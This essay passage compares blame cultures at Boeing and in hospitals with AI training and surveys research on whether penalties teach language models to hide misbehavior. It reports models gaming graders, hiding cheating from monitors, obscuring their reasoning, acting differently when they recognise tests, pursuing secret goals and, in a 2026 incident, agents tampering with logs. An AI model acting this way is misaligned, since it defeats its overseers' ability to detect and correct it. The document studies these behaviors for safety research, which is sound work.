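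Protecting employees who spoke up would have done much less to reduce schedule and cost pressure. Pierson had already spoken, and Campbell's reasons for continuing production would have been the same however well Boeing protected Pierson. Managers also had their own incentives. Boeing gave Teal restricted stock after the MAX's first flight in 2016 to thank him for keeping to the schedule. Someone with the authority to stop production, and no bonus or delivery target at stake, might have responded differently to Pierson.

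Immunity also gives people little reason to disclose facts when they benefit from silence. A just culture can still punish deliberate concealment, but the threat has to outweigh the gain. Suppose that full disclosure about MCAS would have led the FAA to require simulator training, costing Boeing $200 million. If Boeing expected a 10 percent chance that the FAA would find out later and require the training anyway, the fine for concealment would have to exceed $1.8 billion for silence to cost more on average. Boeing's actual losses from the crashes were far larger, but employees who believed that MCAS was harmless had no reason to expect them.

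Fear and schedule pressure can also reinforce each other. A representative who refuses to approve a plane delays its delivery, and the managers responsible for delivering it may influence the representative's pay. Protection from retaliation can help in such cases.

### The 2024 expert panel

After the crashes, Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture. The review panel conducted more than 250 interviews and published the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* in February 2024. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees. Staff doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Koenig (2024) notes that the people who check the company's planes shared these doubts.

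Boeing had reorganized the management of its authorized representatives, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But the panel found that retaliation was still possible through salaries and the rankings that help determine whom Boeing furloughs. As with the discretionary pay awards at Mid Staffordshire, this kind of punishment is hard to prove.

Boeing had adopted James Reason's model of a safety culture, whose five components are a just culture, reporting, learning, flexibility and keeping people informed. The panel judged Boeing's implementation of these components inadequate and confusing. The Air Current also quotes the panel as saying that it had not seen objective evidence of a commitment to safety that matched Boeing's descriptions.

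In Boeing's response, chief executive Dave Calhoun urged employees "to use their voices to speak up", according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. Calhoun was on the board in 2019 when Pierson wrote to it and received no answer. In *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

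### The door plug

AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* notes that the panel's review was already under way when a door plug came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight on January 5, 2024. The plug, which filled an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane soon after it left Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Renton had opened the plug in September 2023 to allow repairs to nearby rivets and had closed it without the bolts. Nobody created the required record of the removal, which would have triggered an inspection.

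In its 2025 final report, the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and also criticized the FAA's supervision. Staff had struggled for years to follow Boeing's procedure for recording removed parts, and the company's attempts to fix this had not worked. Fear could explain a missing record, but so could haste or not knowing that the job required one. The finding about training makes the last explanation plausible, and immunity would not have taught workers when a record was required.

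Fear could also have hampered the investigation. In March 2024 Jennifer Homendy, the chair of the NTSB, told senators that focusing on the names of individual workers might discourage Boeing employees from giving investigators information.

Boeing later said that employees' reports through its Speak Up system had risen by more than 500 percent in early 2024 compared with a year earlier. Defects are unlikely to have increased sixfold, so staff had probably become more willing to report them. But the accident, the publicity and Boeing's appeals for reports came at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The figure also does not show how many problems Boeing fixed.

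The MAX production line failed 33 of 89 checks in an FAA audit after the accident. In September 2025 the agency proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed an authorized representative to approve a MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the representative had decided that the plane did not meet the standards. If the allegation is true, the kind of pressure staff had described in 2016 continued after two crashes and a reorganization.

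### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, on the grounds that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Boeing avoided a trial by agreeing to pay $2.5 billion, of which about $244 million was a criminal fine and the rest was compensation for airlines and victims' families. Prosecutors tried only one employee, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

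In May 2024 the department said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms in December. In 2025 prosecutors made a new agreement, under which Boeing would pay or invest $1.1 billion and avoid a conviction. The judge criticized it but dismissed the case that November.

The criminal fine of $244 million was only slightly more than the minimum discount Boeing would have owed Southwest on its 200 firm orders. A company that expected a fine of that size and thought it would probably not get caught would have had little financial reason to tell the FAA everything.

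## The analogy with AI training: the argument and its weak points

AI developers sometimes depend on a model for information about its own misbehavior, much as a hospital depends on its nurses. If a model writes a program that passes every test, for example, its developers may not be able to tell whether it solved the problem or found a way to fool the tests. Some writers on AI therefore warn that penalties will teach models to hide what they do. Their argument has three premises:

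1. People who expect a penalty for an error tend to conceal it.
2. Developers train AI models partly by penalizing bad outputs.
3. Penalties affect models in much the same way as they affect people.

The first premise is often true, at least when nobody else is likely to discover the error, and the second describes much of AI training. Most of the disagreement is about the third.

*Psychological safety for artificial minds*, a 2025 blog post by a software engineer, makes almost this argument. The engineer remembers a manager who looked for culprits, and colleagues who altered logs to hide embarrassing mistakes. Software teams have since become more forgiving, and the engineer thinks models also need to share their reasoning without fear of punishment. The engineer ends by asking, "why would we expect artificial intelligence to be any different?" *How To Keep AIs From Lying* (2025), a commentary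 on a study in which researchers punished models for lying, asks more cautiously whether such models behave like people.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion in *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), without assuming that models feel fear. He argues that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because developers can penalize only what they detect. He expects this to produce AI that *schemes*, acting cooperative while looking for chances to misbehave unnoticed. His argument is mainly about future systems that get most of their abilities from trial and error, which he thinks is not yet true of language models.

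### How a penalty works

A language model produces text by means of billions of numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict human writing and then often use *reinforcement learning*. The model produces several outputs for a task, and a grader, usually a program or another model, scores each one. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In a simple version, the adjustment for each output is proportional to

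(score − average score) × the change in parameters that would make the output more likely

A penalty lowers an output's score. If the score is below average, the first term is negative and the output becomes less likely. This happens even if the score is never included in the model's input.

A nurse who loses pay after reporting a wrong dose knows about the penalty and probably still wants to look after patients and keep the job, but may reconsider what to tell the manager. A training update, by contrast, changes the parameters that produced the behavior. *Models don't get reward*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, compares reinforcement learning to breeding from the dogs that sit on command, rather than to giving a dog a biscuit for sitting.

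Selection of this kind can still favor concealment. Suppose a model is learning to solve hard programming problems. It can make an honest attempt, cheat openly or cheat and hide it. Passing the tests earns 1 point, and the grader deducts 2 points for any cheating it detects. Honest attempts pass 30 percent of the time, so they average 0.3 points. Cheating always passes. The grader always detects open cheating, so open cheating scores −1. It detects only 10 percent of hidden cheating, so hidden cheating averages 0.8 points.

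Assume that each round of training multiplies the probability of each behavior by e^score, where e is about 2.72, and then scales the results to add up to 100 percent:

| Rounds of training | Honest attempt | Open cheating | Hidden cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| 5 | 55% | Under 0.1% | 45% |
| 10 | 9% | Under 0.1% | 91% |

After one round, cheating falls from 25 to 15 percent, so the penalty seems to be working. After ten rounds, the model cheats on 91 percent of problems, but the grader detects cheating on only 9 percent, down from about 20 percent at the start. Developers who relied on the grader could make the same mistake as a hospital board that welcomes a fall in error reports.

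The result depends on how much hidden cheating the grader misses. If it detected half, hidden cheating would average 0 points, and after ten rounds the model would make an honest attempt more than 99 percent of the time. The break-even detection rate is 35 percent.

### What the update changes

The example treats the three behaviors as independent, but the same parameters contribute to many behaviors, so a penalty for one can change the others. The penalty could remove the model's stable tendency to cheat across situations, make its cheating depend on whether anyone is watching, or stop it from admitting that it cheated.

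Training is most likely to remove cheating if open and hidden cheating have a common source. Suppose the model first chooses whether to cheat and then whether to hide it. It initially hides a fifth of its cheating, so cheating averages −0.64 points, compared with 0.3 for an honest attempt. Training therefore discourages both kinds of cheating unless the hidden share rises above about 72 percent. If the model stops cheating before that point, training has no successful hidden cheating to reinforce.

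A commenter on *Models don't get reward* suggests penalizing detectable deception early in training, before the model gets good at it, and penalizing it much more heavily than honest mistakes. Later penalties might only lead the model to replace obvious lies with subtler ones. The commenter calls the idea speculative, and it works only if a model that is honest while it is weak stays honest as it improves.

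A disposition can also come to depend on whether the model is being watched. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) deliberately produced models that follow a company's policy when watched and otherwise put the user's interests first.

The third effect can occur when the grader learns of the cheating from something the model wrote, such as a comment in the program or the reasoning before its answer. Removing the admission then raises the score as effectively as removing the cheating. In all three cases the grader finds less cheating, so its scores alone can't show which effect occurred.

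### Whether training removes secret aims

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose make the strongest case against treating models like employees. Byrnes's *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose* quotes their essay at length. They describe rewards and punishments for children as crude attempts to influence a brain from outside, and accept that many people still behave selfishly when they can get away with it. Developers, however, can change an AI's circuitry directly. Pope and Belrose argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill someone, training would dismantle the circuits behind the plot and repurpose them to improve performance. In a reply to Byrnes, Belrose says this applies to many kinds of AI as long as developers optimize the system's internals instead of relying on "carrot-and-stick incentives".

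*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* objects that a capable AI could score well while pursuing any of a wide range of goals, so high scores don't show that training has removed bad goals. Byrnes adds that people can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and their brains don't necessarily erase it. He thinks future AI may learn more like brains do, though he finds many of Pope and Belrose's claims plausible for systems trained like current language models.

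*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI risk research group Redwood Research, gives a reason to think an AI's secret plans might disappear. A schemer needs extra reasoning to work out when to stop behaving well. If that reasoning is never used during training, it might gradually be lost.

This applies to a plot that lies idle until after training. The same training that would remove such a plot would strengthen a tendency to hide cheating from the grader, because hiding it raises the score. Pope and Belrose's argument is therefore more reassuring about long-term conspiracies than about the everyday concealment that most resembles a nurse hiding a wrong dose.

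Byrnes considers whether developers could train a model out of scheming with *honeypots*, staged opportunities to misbehave that end in a penalty. He compares the model to a prisoner who has been caught and punished for several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the prison unguarded and a bus is waiting outside, the prisoner will get on it, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail but didn't stop him wanting to be free. The comparison assumes that a training update, like a punishment, leaves the desire intact, which Pope and Belrose deny.

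Another hope is that training favors simple rules, and "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes replies that AI systems already learn rules with exceptions when the exceptions raise their scores. A system playing Pac-Man can learn to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue.

Byrnes also argues that no monitoring will catch everything, so training will always favor misbehavior that goes undetected. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that monitors only have to be good enough that the model can't systematically exploit them. The programming example supports Shah up to a point, since a grader that caught 36 percent of hidden cheating would be enough to favor honest attempts. But that figure is an average, and if the grader caught most kinds of cheating but always missed one, training would favor the kind it missed.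 *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an unwanted behavior that kept growing until a penalty explicitly covered it.

### No career and no memory

Employees who hide errors are often protecting a license, a reputation or a future job. A model has no career to lose and normally keeps no memory from one training episode to the next. A frightened nurse can also think of hiding an error the first time one happens, whereas a model may never try concealment, and training can only reinforce behavior that occurs. In the programming example, if hidden cheating had started at 0 percent, it would have stayed there.

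An organization with a blame culture can select for silence about errors, as a training run can. A hospital that dismissed every nurse who admitted an error would end up with a staff who didn't admit errors, even if no individual nurse had changed.

Shah pointed to a related difference in timescale. Developers score what a model does over a limited period, so training should encourage a secret plan only if it pays off within that period. Byrnes replied that people plan far beyond the period over which they have experienced rewards, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. Byrnes was thinking of future systems that reason about distant consequences, while Shah's point applies more strongly to models that developers train on short, self-contained tasks.

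A model resembles an employee more closely once it has learned how developers train and test it. Language models learn from human writing, which includes explanations of reinforcement learning and many stories of people covering up what they have done. Even without remembering an earlier penalty, a model could infer that admitting a shortcut will lower its score or lead its developers to retrain it. The rate of hidden cheating could therefore start above 0 percent.

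An incident in July 2026 suggests that this can happen. AI agents from OpenAI cheated on a test of hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they tried to trick the scoring system and tamper with logs. In an essay about the incident, Adrianne LaNeave points out that the agents expected the scorer to discover their cheating and disqualify them, although nobody had programmed it to check for cheating.

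LaNeave offers two explanations. Hiding the evidence may be an ordinary strategy for any agent that can predict how an evaluator will react. Or the agents may have been imitating human stories in which a wrongdoer fears exposure and covers things up. Both explanations could apply, and neither requires the agents to have felt shame. Either way, an agent's beliefs about the penalty matter as well as the penalty itself, as they do for a nurse who doesn't trust a hospital's promise not to punish errors.

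LaNeave also proposes a test in which researchers tell some agents exactly what the evaluator can see, what it penalizes and what happens if they disclose a mistake, and leave other agents to guess. If both groups hid their actions equally often, clearer rules would not be the remedy.

### What immunity could mean to a model

A promise of immunity gets pilots to report their errors only if they believe it, and in 1975 they largely ignored one from the FAA. Developers don't always need a model's trust, because training doesn't directly penalize admissions that are left out of the score, whatever the model believes. But a model that reasons about its developers may doubt that they will leave its admissions out, and it has little way to check. It may also expect consequences outside the score, such as replacement by another model.

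OpenAI has tried a form of immunity that it calls confessions. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains that the model first answers a request and then writes a separate report, which lists the instructions it should have followed and whether it followed them. A second grader scores the report only for honesty, and this score does not affect the score for the answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the report to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep any reward it earned by misbehaving.

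As in the aviation system, this is closer to use immunity than to an amnesty. The first grader can still mark down cheating it finds in the answer, just as the FAA can act on evidence from other sources. OpenAI goes further than NASA because it rewards the report itself. The reward doesn't encourage the model to misbehave to have something to confess, since a truthful report of good behavior can score just as well.

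Barak and colleagues argue that honesty should be the easiest way to score well on a confession. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem properly and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader, so it is more likely to score well by cheating. When it then has to report on its answer, it might again have a 50 percent chance of getting away with a lie. But explaining how it cheated is easy, and so is checking the explanation. If an honest confession satisfies the confession's grader more than half the time, it scores better than the lie.

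A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* doubts that this will last. If a model reports that nothing is wrong, checking the report can be as hard as checking the original answer, so models that are good at predicting which lies will succeed might do better by lying. Barak and colleagues accept that a model might confess honestly to what they ask about but leave out problems they did not think to ask about.

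### What each kind of punishment would mean in training

Punishment for reporting, for an error that a report discloses and for an error discovered by other means all have counterparts in training:

| What lowers the score | Example | What training favors |
|---|---|---|
| The act of reporting | The grader prefers confident answers to ones that admit a shortcut | Fewer admissions, with no pressure against shortcuts |
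| The error a report discloses | Developers read a confession and mark down the answer | Less cheating, fewer confessions or both |
| An error discovered by other means | Hidden tests catch cheating, whatever the model says about it | Less cheating, or cheating that the tests miss |

Developers can penalize reporting without meaning to. According to OpenAI, some datasets reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty. Training on them can teach a model to stop admitting doubt, even if its developers want to hear about it.

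Confession training avoids the first two kinds of penalty and keeps the third. It exposes misbehavior without preventing it, so its value depends on what developers do with the confessions. They could repair the faulty tests that made cheating possible, as a hospital could replace two confusing models of morphine pump. But if they used confessions to decide which answers to mark down, they would again be penalizing disclosure.

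### Mistakes and deliberate deception

Aviation is a better precedent for protecting a model that discloses a mistake, such as misreading an instruction, than for protecting one that deliberately deceived its user. The FAA waives penalties only for inadvertent violations, and even supporters of a just culture would punish people who knowingly endanger others. A separate rule, which bars the FAA from using reports made to NASA to penalize people, does cover some deliberate violations. That rule gives limited support for ignoring a model's confession of deception when scoring its answer, but none for ignoring deception that the grader finds by itself.

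It is also harder to tell whether a model acted deliberately. Investigators can ask a pilot what the crew knew and compare the answer with the flight recorder. The best evidence of a model's intent may be a plan to cheat in its written reasoning. If developers penalize such plans, training may remove them from the reasoning without stopping the cheating.

Developers may nevertheless have more reason than the FAA to protect confessions of deliberate misconduct. Pilots might break rules on purpose if they could escape any penalty by filing a form, but a model can't escape a penalty by confessing if the confession has no effect on the score for its answer. Confessions may also be better at revealing deception than mistakes. Barak and colleagues found that models failed to confess more often when they were confused than when they had misbehaved intentionally, since a model can't report a mistake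 it hasn't noticed.

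## What experiments on AI models show about penalties and disclosure

Since 2025, researchers have tested parts of this argument on language models. Models are in one respect easier to study than hospitals, because researchers can copy a model, penalize only one copy, and count the misbehavior themselves instead of relying on reports.

### Penalties for stating an intention to cheat

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning sometimes includes a plan to cheat. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. They used another model, GPT-4o, to monitor it. GPT-4o caught about 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the model's reasoning and 60 percent when it could see only the model's actions.

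Baker's team then lowered the model's score whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in the reasoning. A little of this training made the model more honest and more capable. With more training, the model kept cheating but stopped stating its intention, and the monitor missed most of the cheating. The team advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a blame culture. The developers could learn from the model's reasoning why it had acted as it did, much as a full account from one of Dekker and Laursen's operators would have explained the operator's actions. In both cases, the penalty removed the explanation but not the behavior. But the model could avoid this penalty just by writing something different, so the experiment is weaker evidence about penalties that depend on what a model does.

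### Penalties for cheating that a monitor detects

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) penalized the cheating itself. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on arithmetic puzzles that it could solve honestly or cheat on in several ways. Their monitor always detected one kind of cheating and never the others. Before this training, the model cheated on 4.7 percent of attempts.

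When the researchers trained the model without a penalty, it came to use the detectable kind of cheating on most attempts. When they added a penalty, the detectable kind disappeared, but one of the undetectable kinds rose from 1.6 percent of attempts to about 26 percent. The penalty therefore reduced cheating overall, but because the monitor's count fell to zero, a developer relying on it might have concluded that the model had stopped cheating.

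Changing the size of the penalty made little difference, as Kaplow and Shavell's model would predict when there is no chance of detection. In six simpler tasks with a much smaller model, the cheating that remained under penalties was also mostly undetectable.

The experiment shows that penalties can redirect cheating, but not how often they do. Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors for which penalties had this effect, and their monitors followed simple fixed rules. A developer's monitor might miss cheating at random instead of always missing the same kind, and the model would then have no way to cheat that always escaped detection.

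The researchers also tested an alternative that has no equivalent in a hospital. They added two sets of parameters to the model. When the monitor flagged an attempt, training changed only one of these sets, which the researchers deleted when training ended. Before the deletion, the model used the detectable kind of cheating on up to 38 percent of attempts. Afterwards it hardly cheated, even in ways the monitor could not detect, and its success rate on the puzzles was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

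The monitor did not affect the score, so the model gained nothing by evading it. Reason wanted the office that collects reports to be separate from anyone with the power to punish, with a similar aim. However, the method often taught the intended task less well than penalties did. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) stress in their summary of the work, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, that they tested only small models and simple monitors.

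Another claim about training and deception has held up less well. A paper presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2025 reported that training on human ratings had taught models to mislead their raters. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, traced much of the evidence to major bugs in the code. After fixing the bugs in one experiment, they found no support for the original claim. They don't dispute that human ratings give models an incentive to mislead, but the incentive alone doesn't prove that models do so.

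### Training against covert actions

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reported a more encouraging result from training two OpenAI models to avoid *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They taught the models written principles against such actions, then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for following them. Covert actions fell from 13 percent of test cases to 0.4 percent for o3, and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

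The training used explanation as well as reward and covered a wide range of situations. The tests measured what the models did as well as what they admitted. This seems different from an organization where punishment only stops people from reporting errors.

The models may have behaved well because they recognized the tests. They acted covertly less often when they thought they were being evaluated. Suppose that after training, a model recognizes 80 percent of tests and never acts covertly in those, but does so in 2 percent of the rest. Its measured rate would be 0.4 percent, but its rate in ordinary use, where there are no tests to recognize, would be 2 percent. That is five times the measured rate, though still far below 13 percent.

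The models' beliefs during training may matter too. In the same research, the training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model had been more aware of its graders.

### Pleasing the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to measure how far a model's behavior depends on what it thinks the grader wants. A capable model might recognize a direct statement of the grader's preferences as a test, so they instead trained copies of the model on thousands of fictional memos, articles and similar documents. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while the company's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

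Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the job. The researchers did this with versions of o3 saved early and late in a long run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
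|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended far more on the grader than the earlier version's did. A developer who tested honesty only while the model believed that the grader rewarded it would have missed this and rated the later version as more honest, because it broke 9 percent of its promises instead of 24. Mid Staffordshire's managers similarly looked for evidence that they met the national standards instead of checking whether they did.

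The difference also grew in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators. In other tests, the grader and another authority preferred different programming styles, such as different kinds of quotation mark. Later versions sided more with the grader on average, though the increase was clear in only two of the four main sets of programming tasks and uncertain in the others. Models that other researchers had trained to cheat also followed the grader more than the original models did. For one choice of programming style, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in a cheating version of the open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points compared with 2.

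These results concern versions of o3 without safety training, not the model OpenAI released, and they may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, during a training course. The effect did not appear. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make a model give more weight to its grader, though one small project can't overturn the original finding.

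### Why unrewarded traits spread

Training can discourage admissions of doubt even when the grader doesn't score them. Suppose the grader checks only whether a program works, and half of a model's answers include an admission of doubt. The model mostly admits doubt when its program has faults, so those answers score 0.4 and the others 0.6. If each round of training multiplies an answer's probability by e^score, as in the programming example above, the share with admissions falls to 45 percent after one round and 12 percent after ten. The share falls because admissions tend to accompany faulty programs, which training makes less common.

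Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this kind of change with the Price equation, which biologists use to study evolution. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with relative growth

Relative growth is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability, divided by the average factor. In the example, it is about 0.90 for answers with an admission and 1.10 for the others. The covariance is therefore −0.05, which matches the first fall in the share of answers with an admission, from 50 to 45 percent. When Soubki and colleagues trained language models, the equation closely predicted how the measured traits changed.

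Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier piece based on a toy model, proposed the same hypothesis.

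If a developer has enough computing power for 1,000 rounds of training and uses one task for all of them, a trick that works only on that task gets 1,000 rounds of reinforcement, as many as a general habit of working out what the grader wants. If the developer spreads the rounds evenly over 100 tasks, each trick gets only 10, but the general habit still gets 1,000. Varying the tasks is often a sensible way to stop a model from learning narrow tricks, but it may also favor the general habit. This could explain why o3 came to depend more on its grader, though that is still a hypothesis.

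### Rewards for admitting misbehavior

The nearest match to NASA's reporting system is OpenAI's work on confessions, which scores a model's report on its own conduct separately from its answer. In December 2025 OpenAI described training a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases.

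That figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how honest it was. The model confessed to 91 percent of its misbehavior if it misbehaved in half the cases, but to 78 percent if it misbehaved in a fifth of them. Unlike NASA, OpenAI could calculate this share because it designed the tests and could check the answers.

The results fit the pattern in aviation, where people report more to a body that can't punish them. But the results can't show how much the protection mattered. The model often confessed before this training, and the training made its confessions only modestly more honest. A stronger test would compare two copies of the model, one trained with protected confessions and one trained with confessions that lowered the score for its answer.

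Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, taught GPT-4.1 to admit faults without reinforcement learning. They wrote 385 school-level questions and gave the model two example conversations for each, one with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer. In both, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

Li and colleagues then gave the model long tasks with a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it to keep the goal confidential. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal. The retrained model nearly always admitted it, and falsely admitted to one in at most 1 percent of cases where it had none. The F1 score, which combines the share of secret goals that the model admits with the share of its admissions that are true, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1.

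The retrained model still pursued its secret goals about as often as before. A model can therefore disclose its goals without behaving better, just as the railroad that received the most close-call reports had no measurable benefit from the program. Questioning also recovered all the details of the secret goal in the best of the four tasks but only 28 percent in the worst.

Most of the benefit disappeared when Li and colleagues trained the model only to admit wrong answers they had supplied, without also training it to give wrong answers itself. Training it to call its answers false when it believed they were true also did little to make it more honest elsewhere.

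Some of the improvement may have come from the model becoming less obedient, since admitting a secret goal also meant disobeying an instruction. In a separate test, the retrained model followed the developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent. Li and colleagues doubt that disobedience was the main cause. A more important limit is that they had given the model its secret goals in writing. A model that had picked up a goal during training might be unable to describe it, or might have a stronger reason to hide it.

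### Permission to take a shortcut

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage AI safety research. When the researchers told models during training that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated, but the other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent.

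Their explanation is that human writing associates cheating with bad character, so a model that learns to cheat may also learn to act like a bad character in general, and that permission to cheat breaks this association. The effect has no close parallel in the evidence on organizations. A hospital that allowed nurses to skip the wristband check would expect more skipped checks and have no reason to expect better conduct elsewhere. The result does support Dekker's view that the label people attach to an act can matter as well as the act, although he was writing about people who judge others.

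*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* partly reproduced, on open models, the spread of misbehavior. One version of a small Olmo model became more broadly misaligned, but the effect was uneven.

Permission may also hide misbehavior instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that presented this as its intended behavior. The model gave no harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions under two altered versions of the instruction. With the original instruction, 11.6 percent of its answers were harmful or deceptive. The figure was 21.6 percent when they had trained it on another model's false answers instead of its own.

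These experiments used *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns from fixed examples instead of scores, so they don't directly contradict Anthropic's result. Anthropic's training was also closer to the conditions in which Dubiński and colleagues found less hidden misbehavior. Its models learned from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning, and cheating on a test may be less strongly associated with bad character than deliberate lying.

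Ordinary safety training can have a similar weakness. MacDiarmid's team took models that had learned to cheat and trained them further on chat conversations. The models' misbehavior disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where they acted as agents. Dubiński and colleagues had a better result. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. Harmful answers became very rare, but still made up 0.41 percent of answers when the prompt resembled the programming examples.

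No one penalized disclosure in these cases, so they don't show that fear or its equivalent causes concealment. The model may instead have learned to behave well in one kind of situation but not in another. Under either explanation, a developer who tests only the first kind will see good behavior.

### How to tell removal from concealment

Researchers could train four groups of copies of a model on the same tasks. The first group would get no penalty for cheating. The second would get a penalty only for cheating that a monitor found in the work, and the third would also get one for cheating that the model admitted. The fourth would get the second group's penalty plus a separate reward for honest confessions. Researchers would count the cheating in all four groups using hidden checks that never affected the training.

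After training, the researchers would use Højmark and colleagues' method to convince some copies that the grader now rewards cheating. The possible effects of a penalty would then look different:

| Effect of the penalty | Cheating the monitor finds | Cheating the hidden checks find | Cheating the hidden checks find once the model believes the grader rewards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lost its tendency to cheat | Low | Low | Low |
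| The model cheats only if it expects the grader to approve | Low | Low | High |
| The model cheats in ways the monitor misses | Low | High | High |

If the third group cheated as often as the second but confessed less, penalizing admissions would have discouraged disclosure without improving behavior, as Leape said of hospitals. If the fourth group cheated as often as the second but confessed more, a protected channel would have increased disclosure without weakening deterrence.

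The documents that change the model's beliefs might themselves encourage cheating, so the researchers would also need to give the documents to a model that had never learned to cheat. Any rise in cheating in that model would show how much of the effect came from the documents.

Collecting enough attempts would be easy. A simple comparison needs about 770 attempts from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between cheating rates of 1 and 3 percent. But attempts by the same trained copy are not independent, because they all reflect whatever that copy happened to learn, so the researchers would need many separately trained copies in each group. They would also need more than one kind of model, since Olmo 3 did not respond as o3 did. Even low rates in every column would leave some doubt, because Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts nobody would think to test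 can bring misbehavior back.
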